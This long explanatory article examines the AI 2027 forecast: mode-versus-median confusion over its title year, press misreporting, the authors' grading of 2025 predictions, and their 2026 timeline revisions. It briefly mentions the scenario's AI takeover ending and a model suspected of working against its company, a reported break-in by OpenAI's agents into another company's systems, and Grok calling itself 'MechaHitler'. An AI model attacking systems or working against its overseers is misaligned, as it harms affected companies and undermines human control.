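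The complaint mattered because AI 2027 had reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Marcus thought influential podcasts had promoted the scenario but refused to let him rebut it. He also thought it had helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, since investors pay more for a technology that seems about to arrive.

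### What the authors had already told readers

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he announced that it had moved to 2028, so he can't have invented the longer timeline that November.

On launch day, Alexander gave his introduction on Astral Codex Ten the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move as fast as in the story, and answered, "Sort of no". He said they had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He and other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they could foresee.

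This was harder to find on the scenario's own website. *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog post of 3 May, reproduces the foreword as it stood a month after the launch. The authors called the scenario "our best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Their medians were later than 2027, but they said so only in the first footnote, which was attached to the "best guess" sentence.

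Soon after AI 2027 came out, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observed in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody associated with the project expected events to go as fast as depicted. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. The warning was "tucked away in a few places, such as footnote #1".

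In the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms named Jurkovic, who had worked on the timeline model, as the one possible exception. A commenter, apparently Jurkovic, replied that he didn't expect things to go this fast either. His median for AGI was the second half of 2028, though the progress in the story was close to his "modal timeline". This exchange is useful evidence because it took place before there was any delay to explain.

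Interviewers tended to repeat the date without the qualification. 80,000 Hours introduced AI 2027 as a narrative forecast of how the world might get to "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030". The word "might" was fair, but the introduction didn't give anyone's median forecast.

Later in 2025, Kokotajlo told a critic that the team had moved the footnote up to the title in response to complaints like his. The critic, who had missed it, still found it small and easy to overlook, though he didn't think the team had misrepresented anything. Then, on 22 November, during the new controversy, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They dated the paragraph so that nobody would mistake it for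 part of the original.

### How the most likely year can be an unlikely one

The table gives two invented forecasts for AGI. Their medians roughly match Kokotajlo's in April 2025 and January 2026, but the yearly percentages are only illustrative.

| Year AGI arrives | Forecast in April 2025 | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | – |
| 2026 | 14% | 8% |
| 2027 | 24% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 13% |
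| 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7% | 8% |
| Later or never | 25% | 49% |
| **Mode** | 2027 | 2028 |
| **Median** | middle of 2028 | November 2030 |

In the April forecast, 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but the forecaster gives that year a 24% chance. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, including earlier years, is only 42%.

The two differ because the forecast is lopsided. AGI can't arrive before the present, but it could take decades. Harms expected this shape because AI 2027 built its story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step, which left out wars, tariffs, scandals and other events that are each unlikely, though a few are almost certain to happen. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms thought the worst ones could slow it down by more. The most likely single story is therefore unusually smooth, and reality will probably take longer.

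Other forecasts had the same shape as AI 2027's, so defending it required no special theory. Harms pointed out that the AGI forecasts on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027, while their medians were in 2031.

The table also shows how far comparing an old mode with a new median exaggerates a real change. Between the two forecasts the mode moves by one year and the median by almost two and a half. Going from the old mode to the new median, from the middle of 2027 to November 2030, gives almost three and a half years. In general,

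new median − old mode = (new median − old median) + (old median − old mode).

Only the first bracket measures a change of view. The second is a gap that already existed at publication, and it adds a year in this example.

Measuring from 2027 exaggerates Lifland's revision much more than Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median for AGI had moved by about three and a half years, but the change looks like seven and a half when measured from 2027. The same mistake overstates Kokotajlo's delay by less than half.

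Marcus made a different mistake with the new date. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, which is about right for a median around 2030. But he also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. The January forecast in the table still gives a 33% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Someone who gives those odds hasn't adopted Marcus's view, and would want the government to prepare.

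### The delayed doomsday

The story resurfaced in January 2026, after the authors released their new timeline model. The Guardian and the Irish Examiner ran a report that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It gave the new dates as the early 2030s, instead of 2027, for AI that codes autonomously, and 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years", and Inc said an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. That year was wrong even for the fictional story, where AI kills everyone in 2030 in one of the two endings.

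The AI Futures Project responded by listing errors and naming the outlets that made each one. Several had compared the old modal year with the new model's output. That output came from a single run with every input set to its middle value, which can give a noticeably different date from the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs.

Four of the outlets had also presented results based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's view. The model's website opened with those results until after the articles appeared. Readers therefore saw the year that Kokotajlo had considered most likely in 2025 beside a calculation from Lifland's inputs, and they might reasonably have concluded that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for superintelligence by seven years. His own median for AGI, a somewhat earlier milestone, had moved by about two and a half years.

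The group had explained on the site whose estimates it was showing, but changed the default to Kokotajlo's to avoid further confusion. It also accepted some of the blame for the main error, writing that the comparison was wrong "but tricky" because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

Its complaint that the press had made the authors sound confident about 2027 is less convincing for some outlets than for others. The Irish Examiner's version of the story noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo's November remark. But it did not make clear that Kokotajlo himself had been one of those with a longer timeline, a fact that undermined the article's premise.

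### Where the critics have a point

The critics' case doesn't require anyone to have lied. AI 2027 has a year in its title and tells a story that goes through that year month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess and said they were aiming for accuracy. In their launch post on LessWrong, they presented it as "what we think the future of AI will look like", although they added that they were highly uncertain. Most people who hear about a forecast called AI 2027 will never open a footnote, and its authors wanted to reach far more people than those who do.

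AI 2027 used the year 2027 because it was the lead author's median forecast when work began, not to illustrate a fast future. When his median moved, the story kept its date, and he now justified it by saying that 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. That was true, but a reader could fairly suspect that he found this justification after the date was already set, especially since Alexander admitted that changing it would have been annoying.

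The research behind the story also included a 2027 median for the arrival of a superhuman coder, which came from one version of the April timeline model before it was corrected. Lifland's personal median was later, but someone who had seen the model's figure on the project's own website had some basis for saying that AI 2027 had predicted 2027.

The team's descriptions of the story are also hard to reconcile. If it was faster than 80% of possible futures, the chance of AI progressing at least that fast was about 20%. That fits the team members with medians in the 2030s but fits Kokotajlo poorly, since a median in 2028 would then require about 30% of his probability to fall within the first part of that year. The November clarification obscured the same difference. It called 2027 "our" modal year, though Alexander had attributed that view only to Kokotajlo, and it used "somewhat longer" for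 both Kokotajlo's one-year gap and Lifland's four-year gap. Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction in August 2026, when he said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to depict what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

The team chose the title "AI 2027" with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", a successor to the title of his 2021 essay. He later wrote that, in hindsight, only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027". The team used that third choice as an unofficial subtitle.

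The accusation that Kokotajlo rewrote history in November 2025 is false, because his remark matched what he had announced in February and what Alexander had published on launch day. Neither man had been confident of 2027, and a policymaker who treated it as a firm date went beyond what they wrote. But it is largely fair to accuse them of letting a misleading impression spread. Harms told them almost at once that the qualification was too hard to find, and they took more than seven months to put it in the main text. By then, the people it would have helped had already formed their opinion of the forecast.

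Marcus and the newspapers exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast, but the change was real, and the difference between a mode and a median doesn't explain it. His median had moved later since publication on any consistent measure, and progress had been slower than in the story.

AI 2027 could have prevented much of the dispute by printing a probability next to its title. A "most likely year" could have a 15% or a 45% chance of being right, and a reader planning around AGI needs to know which. The probability also determines how much the forecasters should change their minds if 2027 ends without AGI.

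## How AI 2027's dated predictions were graded

AI 2027 gave dates and figures for many smaller developments leading up to its title year, though it gave no probability for the year itself. The first of these predictions came due in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades on 12 February 2026. They found that the quantitative measures had moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In August they raised the 65% figure to 70–90%.

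The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions, and for some measures, such as uplift, they also had to estimate the outcome. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result.

### Turning a miss into a speed

AI Futures Project assigned a "pace of progress" to each of 15 quantitative predictions. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, 2 that it moved twice as fast, and 0.5 that it moved half as fast. One natural way to calculate this is to divide the gain that happened by the gain the scenario predicted:

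pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

Take SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI to fix. The best score at the start was 72%, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. So the pace was

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19,

or about a fifth of what the scenario predicted.

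Another way to calculate the pace of progress is to compare times. If "mid-2025" means August, the scenario predicted a score of 85% within four months of publication. The best score was still 80.9% at the end of December, almost nine months after publication, so by this method progress was less than about 0.45 times as fast as predicted. The two methods agree only when a measure rises in a straight line.

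The starting value matters just as much. One reader complained in 2025 that AI 2027 didn't specify which existing score it counted as the best. The 72% matches the score OpenAI had announced for o3. Anthropic's models started lower, but they scored higher when they could make several attempts at a problem and submit the most promising one.

| Scores compared | Start | Mid-2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
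| The figures in the February grading | 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Claude models, one attempt | 62% | 74.5% | 0.54 |
| Claude models, choosing among several attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 0.67 |

The prediction missed in all three rows, but the highest pace is more than three times the lowest. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the starting score that made their prediction look worst, so they can't have chosen it to make themselves look good.

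An outside reader graded the predictions more favorably in *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario was published. The reader went through its checkable claims and found that AI had passed the August projection for computer use on 3 October. Another participant in the discussion estimated that AI had nearly reached the August benchmarks in late September, after five months instead of four, which would be 0.8 times the scenario's pace. However, AI didn't reach the projected 85% on SWE-bench Verified that year.

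### Revenue ahead, uplift far behind

Revenue was the scenario's best financial prediction. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI, worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, did not reach that valuation until October. Lifland put the growth in valuation at 44% of the predicted pace. The time method gives about the same figure, since the increase was predicted to take about two and a half months and took six.

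Time horizons grew either on pace or a third slower than predicted, depending on which of the authors' two curves is used. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 was trained with 10^27 FLOP, fifty times as much as GPT-4. The authors' best guess was that no real company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5.

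The worst result was for uplift in AI research, which Lifland has put at 17% of the predicted pace. The story depends on this prediction more than any other. AI 2027 predicted that AI assistance would make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the prediction and the outcome are educated guesses. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and they later decided that their figure for early 2025 had been too high. They estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of that year.

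Kokotajlo's explanation is that uplift rose about as steeply as expected but from a lower level. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project suggested that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. A speed is a strange way to grade such a shortfall, because a late start and slow progress can leave uplift equally far behind the forecast on a given date but imply very different dates for later milestones.

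### Which average to believe

The mean of the 15 individual paces was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category of prediction first and then across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counted individually, they make up 47% of the average. If those seven had a mean pace of exactly 1, the other eight must have had a mean of only

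(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 = 0.53.

The authors averaged by category because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and they can track capabilities directly. That seems right. The seven predictions also largely describe one construction boom, so they are closer to one success than to seven. Averaging by category gave the authors a less favorable headline figure, 65% instead of 84%, though 65% is near the top of the 58–66% range.

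### How 65% becomes a date

In AI 2027, takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by the average of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates depend on which average is used.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
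| 1 | The scenario as written | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest category average | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

Only about three months of this delay had built up by the grading cutoff at the end of 2025. The scenario was nine months in by then, and progress at 0.65 of its pace had covered just under six of those months. The other eight months of delay before takeoff assume that the pace stays the same. If progress had matched the scenario's pace from January 2026, takeoff would have begun around April 2027.

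Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the pace to hold either. They thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow, and adjusting for this with their newer model gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. That range still began before either forecaster's median date for full coding automation, which was 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the same 65% to put the Automated Coder in 2028 and described progress as "close to being on track", which is generous given that the pace was a third slower than predicted.

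Converting the uplift score into a takeoff date can be badly misleading. At 17% of the scenario's speed, takeoff would begin in mid-2035. If uplift is instead growing at the expected rate but about nine months late, as Kokotajlo's explanation implies, takeoff would begin in the autumn of 2027. The same observation is compatible with both dates, and a single pace number isn't enough to tell which is right.

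### The regrade of August 2026

A note added to the February post in July 2026 revised the estimated pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, gave the full regrade, with a range of 70–90% depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged.

The authors wrote that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, which fits the August 2027 date given by the simple division in the table. The fair comparison is therefore with the February grading's late 2027 date, not the mid-2028 date they reached after allowing for slower growth. On that basis, the regrade brought the date forward by about four months rather than a year.

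AI Futures Project also changed the set of predictions, removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It didn't grade the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because it had too little data. It split uplift into separate figures for publicly released AI and for the models companies use internally.

Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the present pace if newer predictions measure the same thing. A reading from August 2026 already includes whatever happened in 2025, so also counting a 2025 reading gives the early months double weight. But if no newer prediction replaces a failed one, dropping it removes the failure from the record and raises the estimate, and the SWE-bench Verified prediction was one of the clearest failures. Removing the computing predictions probably lowered the estimate, since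 most of those had been on pace. Some of the rise from 65% could therefore have come from changing which predictions were counted. Grading the February list against the new data would show whether it did.

The biggest error in August was in public attention. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The survey the authors used to track this had shown no progress toward that figure. They responded that AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier, and wondered whether they "should have picked a better operationalization".

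Tetlock's experts gave similar replies, and a reader objected to this one. The reader thought the prediction had failed in substance as well as by the chosen measure, because most of the public had ignored or dismissed even the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. The reader argued that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. Kokotajlo conceded that, other things being equal, people should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions. He also relayed a different argument, that public attention doesn't make AI progress faster or slower and perhaps shouldn't count towards a timeline at all. That argument is sound, but it applied equally before the measure came out badly. To their credit, the authors reported the result and called it their biggest error.

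### Predictions that have no speed

Most of AI 2027 is prose, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded separately. They were largely satisfied with its predictions for 2025. The scenario described advertisements for AI personal assistants that few people used, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent launched in July with a demonstration of booking a trip, then struggled to find users. The scenario also had people assigning work to coding agents through Slack or Teams. Coding agents took off, but people didn't assign them much work that way. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published.

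Some of the passing grades are debatable. The authors judged AI's ability to help with bioweapons to be "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had done so as a precaution, saying only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. AI 2027 also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 unless a user deliberately provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", which the authors listed as a possible counterexample, though they weren't sure how much users had prompted it.

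A more important difference was in the race between companies, where AI 2027 had started to differ from reality in more than speed. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. Another reader noted that companies seemed to release their best models soon after finishing them, instead of using them privately for months as OpenBrain does. Lifland agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

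The largest miss came in the mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up". In it, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. A collective led by DeepCent soon controls almost half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to a special zone beside the world's largest nuclear power plant. In August the authors wrote that they would probably have heard by now if anything like this had happened, and called the section "more of a miss". They thought two smaller claims had held up. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, against a predicted six, and 12% still looked like a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't reached the level of security against criminal hackers that the story gives OpenBrain by then.

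None of this affected the 70–90% figure. Leaving China out makes sense if the only goal is to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, but less sense for judging the whole scenario, because the Chinese project, DeepCent, drives much of the later plot. For example, when OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve a model it suspects of working against the company, the leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

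### What would have counted against the scenario

Kokotajlo describes a method with four steps: writing a detailed account of how the future will go, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and then adjusting the predicted speed. The forecast can fail at the third step, but the authors never said beforehand how far off course events would have to go. For example, they didn't say whether a neck-and-neck race would count as a failure, or whether it would count if China hadn't centralised its AI companies.

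The calculation can't settle that question, because any pace above zero produces a date. A pace of 0.5 delays takeoff to October 2028 and a pace of 0.2 delays it to January 2034, but the scenario is otherwise unchanged. The formula would fail to give a date only if progress stopped completely or a measure moved backwards. AI 2027 itself said that the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster, so a year of the scenario could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

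The spread of the scores would have been a better test than their average. If the world were following the same path at two-thirds of the speed, every measure should lag by roughly the same proportion. Instead, revenue was ahead, valuation was at 44% and SWE-bench Verified was at perhaps 19%. Some scatter is inevitable with 15 noisy measures, and a few of these results have ordinary explanations. But the authors could have said before grading how much scatter would lead them to reject the idea that the world was following the same path more slowly.

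Results from 2025 are a weak test of AI 2027's distinctive claim, that AI will take off by enormously speeding up its own development, because that claim applies to the period after 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast through 2026 relied heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Someone who expects AI research to resist automation could have drawn the same lines. A perfect score for 2025 would have shown that the forecasters extend trends well, but it would have been much weaker evidence that takeoff follows. They seem to have accepted this, since in February they guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

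The two views should diverge soonest on uplift, so it is awkward that this measure is unstable. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used a new METR estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress to calculate that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift had been the worst-performing measure in February and was now one of the best, although the two scores rest on different estimates and are not strictly comparable. The change favors the scenario's central claim but undermines projecting a date from a constant pace.

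In April 2025, AI 2027 could have included a usable test in a sentence or two, such as a commitment by the forecasters to halve their probability of takeoff before 2030 if AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by less than 10% in mid-2026. Without such a test, the pace of progress is a reasonable basis for revising the predicted dates, but a poor way to find out whether the scenario itself is wrong.

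### How other forecasters did

A pace of 65% is hard to judge without knowing how other people's predictions fared. The best comparison is a survey that the AI Digest, a site Lifland co-founded, ran around the start of 2025. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, so this was not a sceptical group. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Futures Project. The last column of the table below applies the pace formula to the median forecasts, starting from the scores as they stood after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

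| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
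| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The survey's median pace is 1.06, so its forecasters were about right on the typical question, while AI 2027 was too fast. The measures differ, but both groups predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's median was 88% by the end of the year, and AI 2027's figure was 85% by the middle of it. Both were too high, and AI 2027's was more aggressive. Epoch AI was puzzled by the shortfall, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems at least once.

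The revenue miss is partly due to the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year would have been $6.4 billion, but even a forecaster who tripled that would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Forecasters overestimated public concern, as AI 2027 did. People who follow AI closely seem to overestimate how soon everyone else will start worrying about it.

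Over a year of results, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI about as well as those who expected them later, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. One would expect this if the two groups disagree mainly about what comes after the benchmarks.

Over a longer period, AI 2027's error looks unusual. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred.

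### Cotra's two scorecards

Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after she made her forecast. She wrote that she "completely bombed" on revenue, for which she had predicted $17 billion, a little under four times the survey's starting figure. With a starting figure of $6.4 billion, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion, a much smaller miss. She did not combine these errors into one number.

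For 2026 she attached probabilities to her predictions, which AI 2027 hadn't done. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, up from just under five. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low. She also forecast five pairs of easier and harder tasks, including the child's birthday party described earlier. She published her verdicts of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

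| | Easier task (about 80%) | Verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
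| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A game as good as a named favourite | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. With four and a half months left, it had clearly completed two of the easier ones and probably a third. Her overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't establish that, but she also considered how close AI seemed to completing the remaining tasks.

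AI agents had already settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra had been ready to declare her prediction about a mathematics paper beaten. Several people told her they doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. She replied that she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and that the prediction felt beaten "in spirit", but she marked it ambiguous because she had specified a paper.

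She also responded to the result differently from the AI 2027 team. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Although easier milestones were coming early, she didn't think she should mechanically raise that figure. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. The same bias could affect AI 2027's pace of progress, since a benchmark score is much easier to specify than the judgement a researcher needs to decide what to try next.

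## How the authors' forecasts moved back to 2027 during 2026

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their median forecasts to later dates. In April, August and November 2026, they revised them to earlier dates each time. By November, they and their colleagues thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, as it does in their scenario.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
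|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The November forecast is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with an SAR would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

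### April: a faster trend and a lower bar

AI Futures Project said coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its forecasters had expected. METR had updated its time-horizon measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, which was further evidence of fast progress. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI would soon automate their work.

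Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 that his timelines would shorten if time horizons or revenue kept growing fast. The size of his revision is harder to defend than its direction, because he had expected growth in time horizons to slow within a year or two, and a few more months of fast growth hardly contradict that.

He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". To see roughly how much this mattered, suppose the current horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and every doubling takes the same time.

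| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months |

The lower requirement accounts for six months, about a quarter of the total reduction. In Kokotajlo's model, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the actual numbers would be smaller.

When Kokotajlo lowered the requirement, he changed his guess about which test result would correspond to the Automated Coder, not its definition. That's reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than other evidence would suggest for a model with its time horizon. If it was impressive only because its horizon was long, he counted the same fact twice, since the trend already included the model's measured horizon. His one-line explanation doesn't make clear which was the case. He also didn't say whether a disappointing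 model would have led him to raise the requirement.

### August: forecasting from uplift

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the next revision as "Our timelines haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)". That understates Kokotajlo's change. In April he expected the Automated Coder in a little over two years, and four months later, in August, he expected it in 15 months. Lifland's median moved by about half a year, and he still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

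The larger change was in method. The authors now used revenue and coding uplift alongside time horizons, and gave uplift the most weight. Their simplest uplift model assumes that the *extra* speed from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

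log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimated coding uplift at 4, and the authors derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the surveys. Those figures would bring the Automated Coder forward to about May 2027. An uplift of 1.2, near the top of the range METR found in its last trial, would delay it until about May 2029 even if the extra speed doubled every five months. Kokotajlo suspected that the staff were overestimating. He chose the slower doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

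The authors had good reason to look beyond time horizons, because those forecasts depend heavily on the required horizon and on superexponential growth. They had also said they preferred uplift data before they had the result. In December Kokotajlo had wanted uplift studies above all, and in April the team told a reader that a solid uplift trend would be significantly better than METR's trend. The simple uplift model then gave a later date than the median Kokotajlo settled on, so he can't have adopted it just to get an early date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) further supported the change by reporting, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

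Uplift has a clearer target, but the data on it are worse because much of the evidence comes from employees estimating their own productivity, and METR has found that people exaggerate these estimates.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. The authors admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs.

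In August the authors also made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the authors now conceded that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed the opposite. The condition makes the forecasts clearer, but the April and August medians may not be strictly comparable, because anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date just by dropping the allowance.

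### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision was based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

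METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

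Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

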